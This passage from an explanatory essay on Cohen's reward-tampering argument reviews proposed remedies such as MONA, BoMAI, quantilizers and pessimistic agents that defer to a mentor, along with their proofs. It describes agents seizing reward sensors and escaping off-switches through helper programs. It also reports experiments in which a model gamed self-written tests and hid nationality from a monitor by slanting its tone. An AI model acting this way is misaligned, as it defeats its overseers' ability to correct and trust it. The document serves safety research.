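The first assumption is that the agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does. Making the agent worse at this is hardly practical. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen gives the example of an agent that talks to a depressed patient. It could not outperform a human therapist unless it were at least as good at working out what might be causing the depression. The alternative is to give the agent a correct model of its world, so that it doesn't need to form hypotheses. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, for example, knew the rules of Go from the start and only had to find good moves.

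*Current-reward-function optimisation*, the remedy that Everitt and colleagues analyse, also depends on such knowledge. Let $R(S_t;\Theta)$ be the reward that a function with parameters $\Theta$ gives to the state of the world at time $t$. Tampering with the function changes $\Theta$. An ordinary agent choosing at time $k$ scores each future state with the parameters that will be in force by then, and the redesigned agent scores every state with the parameters in force now:

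$$\sum_{t\ge k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\text{becomes}\quad\sum_{t\ge k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

In their running example, an agent on a grid earns a point per step for each diamond in a goal area and loses a point for each rock there. Suppose the grid has one diamond and three rocks, and the agent can edit its reward function so that each rock earns a point instead. The ordinary agent makes the edit, pushes everything into the goal area and collects 4 points per step. The redesigned agent scores this plan with its current reward function, which gives $1-3=-2$, so it brings in only the diamond.

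This removes the agent's reason to edit the function, but not its reason to feed the function false inputs. How serious that is depends on what the function takes as input, and Cohen finds no good choice for the real world. If the input is the full state of the world, the agent can't see it. If it is the whole history of actions and observations, the designers would have to work out in advance what every possible history implies about the world. If it is only the latest observation, the agent can manipulate it, and even an unmanipulated observation can be ambiguous, since a pitch-black image might come from a wonderful world or a terrible one. Cohen therefore objects that the separate remedy for false inputs needs a known environment, which programmers can supply for a board game but not for Earth.

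### A bias towards the intended goal

The argument does not apply to a chess program because the program has a large inductive bias towards the distal model, contrary to the third assumption. The bias needed can be estimated for an agent that halves a hypothesis's prior weight for every extra bit in its description. In the example of the box and the camera, such an agent with $\gamma = 0.999$ runs the test if the proximal model has a weight above about 0.15%, so the proximal model would have to be ten bits longer than the distal one to prevent the test. With $\gamma = 0.999999$, it would have to be twenty bits longer. A chess program easily has that much bias. An agent that already models the real world probably does not, because pointing to the camera takes about as many bits as pointing to the box.

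If an agent is confined to a narrow world, someone has to find a small problem whose solution is useful outside that world. Cohen mentions AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. But he argues that any agent advanced enough to be dangerous would be better than people at spotting such problems, so its operators would have little reason to confine it to one. He also expected developers to build agents on top of pre-trained models of the real world, and today's language-model agents fit that prediction.

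Even a narrow environment can also have bugs that let an agent act outside its intended rules. Everitt and colleagues describe a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.

Another way to favour the intended goal is to change the kind of information the agent gets about it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent watches a person act instead of receiving a reward, infers which goal would explain the actions, and pursues that goal. An *assistance game* makes this a joint task in which the person and the agent share one payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on.

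Cohen argued on Hear This Idea that the ambiguity remains after the change. A machine records the person's actions and passes them to the agent. Everything the person did reliably led to human-like actions being recorded on the machine, so that may have been the person's goal, or the person may have acted to bring about good things. An agent that pursued the goal of having such actions recorded would seize the machine and keep entering them. In his essay, Cohen concludes that the type of goal information is not the central issue for an agent that doesn't know its environment.

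The best defence of assistance games against the tampering argument comes from the causal diagrams. Everitt and colleagues explain that if something affects an agent's payoff only through the agent's own decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. In an assistance game, the person's recorded behaviour affects the payoff only in this way. Faking the recordings would destroy evidence the agent needs without changing what the person wants. Reward is different because the agent tries to collect it as well as learn from it.

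This reply works only if the agent is certain that its payoff concerns the person and not the recording. The designers would have to build in that certainty, but under the third assumption, advanced agents are unlikely to have such a bias. Cohen concedes that an agent may find the proximal model less plausible here than it would with reward. That seems right for ordinary behaviour, since people rarely buy groceries in order to have the purchase recorded. It is less reassuring when people perform a task specifically to produce training data, because then the proximal explanation is true.

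*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, points out that an agent that learns its goal while acting on it faces further problems. For example, it may steer its learning towards a goal that is easier to satisfy.

### Experiments that cost too much

The fourth assumption is that the agent can test the two models against each other without giving up much reward. This fails for a *myopic* agent, one that cares only about the near future, because any test gives up a significant share of the reward it cares about. If $\gamma$ is 0.6 or less, the test with the piece of paper does not increase the agent's discounted reward, even if the agent is sure of the proximal model. But such an agent values a reward five steps away at most 8% as much as the same reward now, so it is not much use for long projects.

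Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour's reward would try to take over the world. But he worries that an agent that cares about reward until a timer runs out may be able to stop the timer. The safe horizon then depends on how long it would take the agent to stop the timer rather than to take over the world.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the safety of a short horizon without losing the long projects. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the agent maximises only its immediate reward, but part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

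$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_\pi\left(r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the ordinary reward for the step and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Training rewards foresight only through this approval. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it has no reason to prepare a trick that will earn reward three steps later unless the overseer also approves of the first step. Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of this with causal diagrams. A MONA agent can gain only by controlling the current state, reward and approval, whereas an ordinary agent can gain by controlling every later state and reward. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

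They tested the method in three settings. The one closest to the box and the camera is a small grid world where the agent should push one block into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a block go in. The agent earns 1 per block and loses 0.01 per step, so it does best by parking a block in front of the camera and then pushing both blocks into the hole. Agents with a long horizon learned to do this, while the fully myopic agent, guided by accurate approval, pushed in one block and stopped. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon still gave good results without tampering, but a developer who can't detect tampering would have trouble finding it.

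The other two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests covered whether they were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that were correct and trivially easy, followed by code that passed them and did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA used exactly the same rewards. It scored lower on the measured reward and higher on the held-back tests. (The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.)

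In the last setting, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of \$61,468 and expenses of \$61,113, the model praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English teacher with identical finances, it warned of "very little disposable income". The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and swapping the nationalities did not affect its decisions.

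The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the outcome as the approval. The model again learned to slant its summaries, this time to influence the frozen copy. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing how it turned out.

Cohen had dismissed a similar idea in his 2022 essay. He argued that people don't know the true long-term value of an agent's most creative plans, so an agent that learns from their estimates will just take the action that a person would consider most promising. He thought such an agent would be no more capable, and no safer, than one that imitates a person who thinks before acting. Farquhar and colleagues reply, in effect, that judging a plan is easier than inventing one, so approval can teach an agent steps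 that its overseer would never have thought of. Their argument is stronger, but the agent is still limited by what its overseer can recognize as good. They concede that MONA would be unlikely to find anything like AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a blunder until the game was over.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Steps must therefore be too small for the agent to do serious harm in one, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

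Myopia also does not protect against mistakes. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a hypothetical myopic agent that tries to imitate humans, sees someone buying paperclips, wrongly infers that humans tend to acquire them, and starts turning the universe into paperclips.

### Agents that stop seeing rewards

An agent that knows it will receive no rewards after training cannot run the test, but it can still maximise the reward it would have received. A rational agent would then maximise the average of the two goals, weighted by how plausible each model is. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither goal can dominate just because its rewards are enormous. Cohen expects a very capable agent to pursue both almost fully. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and devote vast resources both to protecting the camera and to raising the number on the box. The universe would then be excellent apart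 from a heavily guarded camera. This outcome is tolerable, but it requires the distal model to have a reasonable share of the weight. If its share were one in a billion, the agent would give up almost anything the box measures for a slightly safer camera.

Cohen's essay groups three earlier designs with this one:

- An agent by Rohin Shah and colleagues assumes that somebody arranged the world for a purpose before the agent was switched on, and infers the purpose from how things stood at that moment.
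- Tom Everitt's counterfactual reward agent estimates what rewards it would have seen under a fixed policy known to be safe, and learns about its goal only from those. The safe policy presumably never tampers, so it never provides evidence for the proximal model.
- In inverse reward design, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent treats the rewards from training as clues to a true reward function that it never sees. It then maximises the worst case over several plausible reward functions, which makes it a relative of the pessimistic agent.

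Cohen thinks Everitt's is the most likely of the three to work as intended. The other two need a description of what the designers could have done differently, and he tried and failed to find a satisfactory one.

All these agents lose the ability to keep refining their goal, and Cohen doubts that many developers would accept this without a good reason. Preventing an agent from learning about its goal is also harder than it sounds. A chatbot with frozen weights still receives information about its goal if it treats a user's "perfect, that's great" as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can still tamper with that information.

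### A sealed room

The fifth assumption is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that theory does not rule out. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a setup intended to make theory rule out taking control of the world to get reward. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and its remaining steps all count as zero reward.

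BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode. That reward is already fixed by the time its actions can affect the outside world, so gaining power there would not increase it. Older proposals for boxing an AI let it talk to someone outside, whom it might persuade to do almost anything, but BoMAI's setup puts that person in the box too. BoMAI still learns from all of its earlier episodes. Like the later pessimistic agent, it leaves exploration to a human mentor, and Cohen and colleagues proved that it eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would.

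Even BoMAI might adopt a version of the proximal model. In this version, its reward is whatever a certain memory cell on the computer contains, and it could trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that changes the cell. This hypothesis fits the data perfectly if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram that looks safe does not guarantee a safe agent. The same warning applies to the causal defence of assistance games.

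Their solution is a prior that penalises memory use within an episode. Each world-model is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only $\ell$ cells during one. Its prior weight is proportional to $c^{\ell}$, where $c$ is a number between 0 and 1. A model of the room alone can leave the outside world frozen during an episode and update it afterwards. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to simulate them during the episode, which should take more cells. With $c = 0.01$, three extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of a million. If every sufficiently accurate but dangerous model needs more memory than the true model, then BoMAI will probably use only harmless models from some episode onwards. The probability approaches 1 as $c$ approaches 0.

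The evidence for that condition is thin. On a leaderboard of agents for simulated tasks, Cohen and colleagues found that memory use grew with environment size among agents scoring above the median. The theorem also covers only the long run. The later paper *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) states that it can offer only informal claims about what happens before then, and that BoMAI is not practical.

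Even a practical version of BoMAI could not run a factory or fix a server, because it can help only through what the operator understands and remembers on leaving the room. The operator might also leave believing something false, since BoMAI's reward depends on convincing the operator. Cohen considers this kind of failure acceptable because people can keep adjusting a system that fails without catastrophe.

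### Contests with overseers

The remaining assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat humans in a contest. Many familiar safety measures rely on this being false, and Cohen's essay is harsh on them. If a human must approve every action, the agent has to avoid actions that look suspicious, but any plan for gaining power already required that. If people can switch the agent off, it can first set up a helper program that carries on without it.

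In AI debate, two agents argue opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each is supposed to expose the other's tricks. Cohen replies that this is like expecting neither basketball team to score because the other team is on the court. He also points out that a method has to stay safe across many uses. If it has an independent 80% chance of being safe each time, it has less than a 20% chance of staying safe through eight uses. These measures may work well on agents weaker than their overseers, so relying on them limits how capable the agent can be.

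### Declining the experiment

The second assumption is that the agent weighs what it would gain and lose by learning, and acts rationally on the result. Two kinds of agent violate this assumption but still use reward to choose among plans.

One is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor designed for cases where a goal leaves out things its designers care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of her work, gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer starts from a base policy, such as the behaviour of human traders. It ranks the actions by reward and samples from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how often the base policy would take them. If the base policy $D$ takes action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with probability

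$$Q_q(a)\le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

The expected harm from any kind of side effect is therefore at most $1/q$ times what it was under the base policy. Suppose that one in a million of the traders' plans would crash the market, at a cost of \$10 billion. The expected cost of a trader's plan is then \$10,000. If those plans also make the most money, a maximiser is certain to pick one, and the cost is \$10 billion. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks one at most once in 10,000 times, for an expected cost of at most \$1 million. Similarly, if people hardly ever hold paper in front of the camera, a quantilizer will hardly ever do it.

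The bound has to apply to whole plans, because an agent that sampled separately from the top 1% at each of three steps could make a particular sequence a million times more likely.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the true value of an action can fall far below the measured reward but exceed it only by a limited amount. If the error is unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. Carey also tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$, trained on the best of 3,835 human attempts, did much better than plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learning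 but did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these, a pinball game, was the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey had only 380 pinball games, so the top tenth contained 38, which may be too few to learn from.

A smaller $q$ improves performance but weakens the guarantee. Cohen suggested on Hear This Idea that even $q = 10^{-12}$ might be safe with an exact copy of a human policy, because the agent would still never do anything a human would never do. But a learned copy is never exact. In a slightly new situation, a good predictor might give a disastrous plan a one-in-a-million chance only because it can't rule the plan out. That probability is a million times $q$, so the quantilizer can choose the plan every time, as an ordinary maximiser would. Cohen also worries that quantilizers may be too limited to count as very advanced agents.

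This assumption also fails for the pessimistic agent, as the example of the box and the camera shows. With $\gamma = 0.999$, carrying on is worth 0.6 under both models. Testing is worth 0.999 if the proximal model is right and 0.5994 if the distal model is right. The pessimist compares the worst cases, 0.6 and 0.5994, and carries on. It would do so even if it gave the proximal model a weight of 90%, as long as the distal model stayed in its plausible set. A value-maximiser would run the test if it gave the proximal model a weight above about 0.15%.

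The margin in this example is tiny, and it would vanish if the test had no downside. Stronger protection has to come from other plausible world-models in which doing something new goes badly wrong, for instance because the operators catch the agent and shut it down. The set of plausible models must be wide enough to include these, but the agent will then also refuse many new actions that are harmless and useful. It therefore needs a mentor to show it what is safe. It also needs a good measure of its own uncertainty, and Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, acknowledges that this requires more efficient algorithms.

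| Assumption | Design that drops it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms good hypotheses about an unknown world | Known environment, with current-reward-function optimisation | Someone must write a correct world-model |
| It learns rationally | Quantilizer | Limited ability; the bound fails if the base policy is a poor copy |
| It learns rationally | Pessimistic agent | Needs a mentor; passes up useful novelties |
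| It has no large bias towards the intended goal | Narrow world, such as chess | Someone must find a narrow problem worth solving |
| It has no large bias towards the intended goal | Assistance game | The designers must build in the bias |
| Testing is possible and cheap | Myopia, including MONA | No plans beyond the overseer's understanding; single-step cheating remains |
| Testing is possible and cheap | No rewards after training | The agent cannot refine its goal |
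| Lasting control of reward is achievable | BoMAI | Acts only through an operator in a sealed room; not yet practical |
| The agent wins contests with people | Human approval, off-switches, debate | Works only on agents weaker than their overseers |

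## How does a pessimistic agent choose between acting and asking its mentor?

At every timestep, the agent that Cohen and Hutter designed in 2020 finds the plan with the best worst case. It then either takes that plan's next action or lets its mentor choose the action. Planning for the worst case makes the agent cautious, and deferring to the mentor lets it learn about actions it would be too cautious to try.

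### Ranking the world-models

The agent starts with a countable set $\mathcal{M}$ of world-models, which means that someone could number them in a list. The list can be infinite, and it can include every world that a computer program could simulate. At each timestep the agent ranks the world-models by posterior weight, so that $\nu^1$ is the most probable, $\nu^2$ the next, and so on. It keeps the fewest whose total weight exceeds the pessimism parameter $\beta$:

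$$\mathcal{M}_t^\beta=\{\nu^1,\dots,\nu^k\},\qquad k=\min\Big\{j:\ \sum_{i=1}^{j}w(\nu^i\mid h_{<t})>\beta\Big\}$$

This set replaces $\mathcal{M}'$ in the general formula for pessimism, so the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case value among the world-models it kept. It considers only deterministic policies, which never choose actions at random. When $\beta$ is close to 0, the agent keeps only the most probable world-model and plans as if it were true. Raising $\beta$ adds less probable models, which can lower a policy's worst-case value but never raise it.

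On Hear This Idea, Cohen described an agent that more or less believes "things will go poorly for it within reason". The worst world-model can differ from plan to plan, as if an adversary saw the plan first and then chose among the plausible worlds. Cohen has suggested a practical version might use a real adversary, a program that searches for a simple world-model consistent with past observations that makes the agent's plan look bad.

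### The decision to ask

The agent also keeps a posterior over *mentor-models*, which are hypotheses about the mentor's policy. It updates this posterior only at timesteps when the mentor acts. To decide whether to ask, it calculates three numbers:

- $X$: The agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight. $X$ is the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
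- $Y$: This is the *pessimistic value*, the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan.
- $Z$: This is random noise, always positive.

The agent asks if $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$. It is therefore more likely to ask when the mentor has a good chance of doing much better.

Drawing a hypothesis from the posterior is called Thompson sampling, and agents normally use it to choose their own actions. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved that an agent that does this eventually performs optimally on average, but it also has to explore every trap. In Cohen and Hutter's design, a draw can only lead the agent to ask its mentor for help, so the mentor does the exploring.

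The noise $Z$ must sometimes be arbitrarily small, so that even a slight lasting advantage for the mentor leads the agent to ask now and then. It must also sometimes exceed 1, so that the agent keeps some chance of acting for itself however good the mentor looks. A uniform distribution between 0 and 2 meets both conditions, and the chance of asking is then at most one half unless $Y = 0$.

When $Y = 0$, every plan is worthless in some plausible world, so the agent has no basis for choosing among them and must ask its mentor. Cohen and Hutter call this the *zero condition*. To ensure that it eventually stops occurring, the designers must keep all real rewards above a fixed positive minimum. According to Cohen, the safety theorem would still hold without this minimum, and only the performance results would fail.

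### A choice between two roads

Suppose an agent chooses between a shortcut and a detour every day. To keep the arithmetic simple, it cares only about the next reward ($\gamma = 0$), so the value of a road is whatever it pays that day. The agent considers three worlds. In world A, with weight 0.90, the shortcut pays 1 and the detour 0.8. In world B, with weight 0.08, the shortcut pays 0 and the detour 0.8. In world C, with weight 0.02, the shortcut pays 1 and the detour 0. An ordinary Bayesian agent takes the shortcut, which pays 0.92 on average, against 0.784 for the detour. The pessimistic agent's choice depends on $\beta$:

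| $\beta$ | Worlds kept | Shortcut's worst case | Detour's worst case | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | A | 1 | 0.8 | Takes the shortcut and never asks |
| 0.95 | A, B | 0 | 0.8 | Takes the detour, or asks with a chance of 4.6% |
| 0.99 | A, B, C | 0 | 0 | Must ask |

The 4.6% chance of asking assumes that $Z$ is uniform on $(0, 2]$ and that the agent has two equally weighted mentor-models, one that always takes the shortcut and one that always takes the detour. At $\beta = 0.95$ the pessimistic value is 0.8, so the agent can ask only if $X$ is 1. For that, it must draw the shortcut mentor-model (probability 0.5) and a world where the shortcut works (probability 0.92). $Z$ must also be below 0.2 (probability 0.1). The chance of asking is therefore $0.5 \times 0.92 \times 0.1 = 0.046$.

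If world A is true and the mentor takes the shortcut, the agent first asks after about 22 days on average. The mentor earns 1, which rules out world B, and from then on the agent takes the shortcut by itself. If the mentor takes the detour instead, the agent learns that its mentor wouldn't take the shortcut, so $X$ can never exceed 0.8. The agent then never asks again and takes the detour forever, although the shortcut would earn more. At $\beta = 0.99$ the agent has to ask on the first day, but one demonstration is enough, because whichever road the mentor takes, the result rules out one of the two bad worlds. The agent can safely take the same road afterwards.

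The agent draws a single pair of hypotheses because averaging over all of them could keep it from ever asking the mentor. Suppose the example had only worlds A and B, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and $\beta$ were still 0.95. The shortcut's average reward would be 0.75, so the mentor's average value would be 0.775, below the pessimistic value of 0.8. The detour gives the same reward in both worlds, so taking it would never change these numbers. An agent that used the average would never ask and never learn about the shortcut, while an agent that draws a pair at random would still ask on about 3.8% of days.

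Restricting the agent to deterministic policies makes it more cautious at $\beta = 0.99$ than the general minimax formula would. An agent that could randomise might take the shortcut with probability 4/9, a policy with a value of at least 0.44 in all three worlds. The zero condition would then not apply, and the agent might choose the road without asking its mentor. Cohen and Hutter justify the restriction on the grounds that some deterministic policy is always optimal, but this is true of a single world and not of a worst case over several.

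### Computing the plan

A far-sighted agent has much more to calculate. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent by considering every possible history over a limited number of future steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of at most 0.01, the algorithm has to look 44 steps ahead. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are about $5 \times 10^{39}$ histories of that length.

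The algorithm also takes a new minimum at every step, so the worst world-model can change during a plan, whereas the definition uses one world-model for the whole plan. The algorithm can therefore be more pessimistic than the agent it approximates.

Any practical version would have to predict the world approximately, and its errors would affect both $X$ and $Y$. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives margins within which an approximate predictor leads to the same decisions about deferring to a mentor as an exact one. It also gives a counterexample showing that an approximation can preserve those decisions and still be unsafe, because the agent may fail to avoid particular events.

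### Matching the mentor

For their performance results, Cohen and Hutter assumed that the agent's world-models include the true environment and that its mentor-models include the mentor's true policy. They then proved that, with probability 1, the plausible world-models come to agree with the true environment, the agent's policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the agent's chance of asking the mentor goes to 0.

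The first result concerns *merging*. Two models merge if the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. In *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009), Hutter proved that every model either merges with the true one or loses all its weight relative to it. That proof is not enough here, because the plausible set can change with every observation and the list of models can be infinite. As each bad model loses its weight, new ones from further down the list could keep taking its place. Cohen and Hutter ruled this out by proving that the limits of all the posterior weights add up to 1. A finite group of models therefore ends up with nearly all the weight, and the plausible set eventually contains only models from such a group, all of which merge with the true model.

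Merging applies only to futures that could follow from the actions the agent and its mentor actually take. If neither ever takes the shortcut, world B can remain plausible forever, because it differs from world A only in what happens after the shortcut. The agent therefore stays pessimistic about anything new even as its predictions become accurate.

The main performance result compares the value of the pessimistic policy $\pi^\beta$ with that of the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ in the true environment $\mu$:

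$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V_\mu^{\pi^\beta}(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\pi^m}(h_{<t})\right]\ge 0$$

For any margin, however small, there is a time after which the agent's policy is never worse than the mentor's by more than that margin.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy were better by some fixed margin at infinitely many timesteps. The true world-model and the true mentor-model always keep at least some fixed weight, so at each of these timesteps the agent would have at least some fixed chance of drawing both, drawing a small $Z$ and asking. Cohen and Hutter show by induction that it would also keep a fixed chance of asking $k$ times in a row, for any $k$. The plausible models would therefore learn to predict what happens when the mentor acts for $k$ steps. If the mentor's advantage came from those steps, a plan that began with the same steps would have a better worst case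 than the agent's own plan, which is impossible because the agent already picks the plan with the best worst case. The advantage would therefore have to come from rewards more than $k$ steps away. Those rewards add at most $\gamma^k$ in total, or about 0.005 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = 50$. A large enough $k$ makes this total smaller than the fixed margin, which is a contradiction.

The result on asking follows from a more general form of this theorem, which covers every pair of a world-model and a mentor-model that keeps some weight in the limit. For all these pairs, $X$ eventually exceeds $Y$ by a negligible amount at most. Since the noise $Z$ is always positive, the chance that $X$ exceeds $Y + Z$ goes to 0.

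Cohen and Hutter proved that the chance of asking the mentor goes to 0, but the requests may never stop. In a comment on Cohen's post announcing the design, Rohin Shah wrote that the agent queries the mentor "finitely many times", which is a stronger claim than the one they proved. If the chance of asking at step $t$ were $1/t$, it would go to 0, but the expected number of requests would grow without limit, reaching about 7 after a thousand steps and 14 after a million.

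### Limits without deadlines

These results imply that the agent eventually matches its mentor, but they don't give a rate of convergence. Convergence can be extremely slow if the agent considers every computable world. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that such an agent's confidence in a statement about the whole future, such as "no reward will ever be negative", can grow more slowly than any computable function.

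Like asymptotic optimality, the results measure value from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap counts as matching its mentor if the mentor couldn't escape either. Any protection against traps has to come from the separate safety theorem.

Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, and they explain that traps make *regret* bounds impossible in general environments. Jan Leike, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines regret as the total reward that an agent can expect to lose by not following the best policy from the start. If $G_m(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in its first $m$ steps, its regret is

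$$\max_{\pi'}G_m(\pi')-G_m(\pi)$$

A class of environments is learnable if some algorithm guarantees, in every one of them, that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $m$, so that the average regret per step shrinks to zero. Leike repeats an example from Hutter's earlier work in which this fails, a version of the "Heaven or Hell problem" with bounded rewards. One door leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it picks the left door, its regret is $m$ in one of the two possible environments. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is $m/2$ in both.

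One solution is to assume that mistakes become easier and easier to recover from. Leike proved that regret can then grow more slowly than $m$. Another is to let the agent ask for help, which *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) does for a finite number of finite MDPs.

The example of the doors supports Cohen and Hutter less than it seems to. It rules out a general bound on regret relative to the best policy, but their agent only has to match its mentor, and it can ask a mentor who knows the right door. A rate relative to the mentor might therefore be possible, and Ebtekar and Cohen later proved one for a simpler agent.

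### Doing better than the mentor

An agent that only matched its mentor would have little advantage over one that imitates the mentor. Cohen and Hutter wondered whether their agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as $\beta$ approaches 1, but they found a simple case in which it doesn't.

At each step the mentor tosses a fair coin and chooses "heads" or "tails" accordingly. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives a reward of 1/2, so the mentor's policy has a value of 3/4. Cohen and Hutter proved that, for any $\beta$ below 1, the agent's long-run share of heads is strictly above one half with probability 1. An observer who recorded enough of the agent's choices could tell that they don't come from a fair coin.

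The proof relies on discounting. The agent's value must approach at least 3/4, measured from any late timestep, including one where it chooses tails. If heads never got ahead of tails after such a step, the best the agent could do would be to alternate, starting with tails. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this has a value of only about 0.737, because each higher reward comes one step after a lower one. So heads must get ahead within a fixed number of steps, 48 for this $\gamma$. This guarantees at least about 51% heads and an average reward of about 0.755.

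That is a small improvement for such an easy problem. An agent convinced that heads always gives more reward would choose it every time. But the mentor rarely produces a very long run of heads, and a plausible world-model might predict disaster after such a run, so the theorem can't guarantee that the agent will always choose heads.

For complex environments, Cohen and Hutter offer only informal arguments that the agent would outperform a human mentor. An agent with almost no pessimism plans nearly optimally given its most probable world-model, which people don't do. Unless performance drops suddenly as $\beta$ rises, a more pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than a person. They also ask how often people fail to exploit a pattern that is 99% likely to be real given their observations, and hesitantly answer "very often". They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to exploit such patterns.

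The second argument leaves out how the agent builds its plausible set. Suppose a pattern is 99.5% likely, but that weight is divided equally among a thousand world-models that share the pattern and differ in other details, so each has about 0.1%. A single rival model without the pattern has 0.5%, so it ranks first and enters the plausible set at every $\beta$. If the rival predicts that acting on the pattern leads to disaster, the agent won't act on it, even though the pattern is almost certainly real. Cohen and Hutter call their rule rough, but this kind of splitting would be common in a rich set of world-models.

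Cohen was less optimistic about high values of $\beta$ when he announced the design. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and one pessimistic enough to be safe "might never learn to be particularly superhuman". But he thought a much lower $\beta$ would deter the agent from taking over the world to control its reward, because the plausible set would only have to include the distal model.

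## What exactly does the safety theorem guarantee?

Cohen and Hutter's performance results hold only in the limit, but their safety theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime, starting from its first step. Under the theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an *unprecedented event*, meaning one that has never happened before in the agent's history. In a comment on the post that announced the design, Rohin Shah gave the example of a big red button, which the agent will very probably never press unless it has seen the mentor press it.

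Formally, an event $E$ is a set of histories that end in an action, and it happens at time $t$ if the history up to and including the action $a_t$ belongs to the set. For the button, $E$ contains every history whose last action is a press. Cohen and Hutter call their result the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem:

$$P(\text{the agent itself is ever the first to cause } E)\ \le\ \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

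Here $\beta$ is the pessimism parameter, the share of the posterior that the plausible set must cover, and $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ is the prior weight of a false world-model, $\mu_E$, divided by $w(\mu)$. This model matches the true environment exactly until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. The words "the agent itself" exclude every step at which the mentor chooses the action.

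### Why the agent holds back

The proof begins with what the agent can learn about the copy. Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ and $\mu$ give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Bayes' rule therefore keeps their ratio fixed, as it does for the distal and proximal models before any tampering:

$$w(\mu_E\mid h_{<t})=c_E\,w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$$

No amount of ordinary experience can provide evidence against the copy. The plausible set covers more than $\beta$ of the posterior, so the models outside it have a total weight below $1-\beta$. The copy must therefore be in the set whenever its own weight exceeds $1-\beta$, which holds as long as the truth's posterior stays above $(1-\beta)/c_E$.

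The true hypothesis can lose weight through bad luck. Coin B from the first section lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. Suppose the 90% hypothesis is true and starts with a weight of 0.5. One toss raises this weight to 0.9 if the coin lands heads and lowers it to 0.1 if it lands tails. The inverse of the weight starts at 2 and moves to 1.11 or 10, so its average after the toss is still $0.9\times 1.11+0.1\times 10=2$.

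This holds in general. Let $\mu(h_{<t})$ be the probability that the true model gave to all the observations and rewards so far, and let $\xi(h_{<t})$ be the average of the probabilities that all the models gave to them, weighted by the prior. Then

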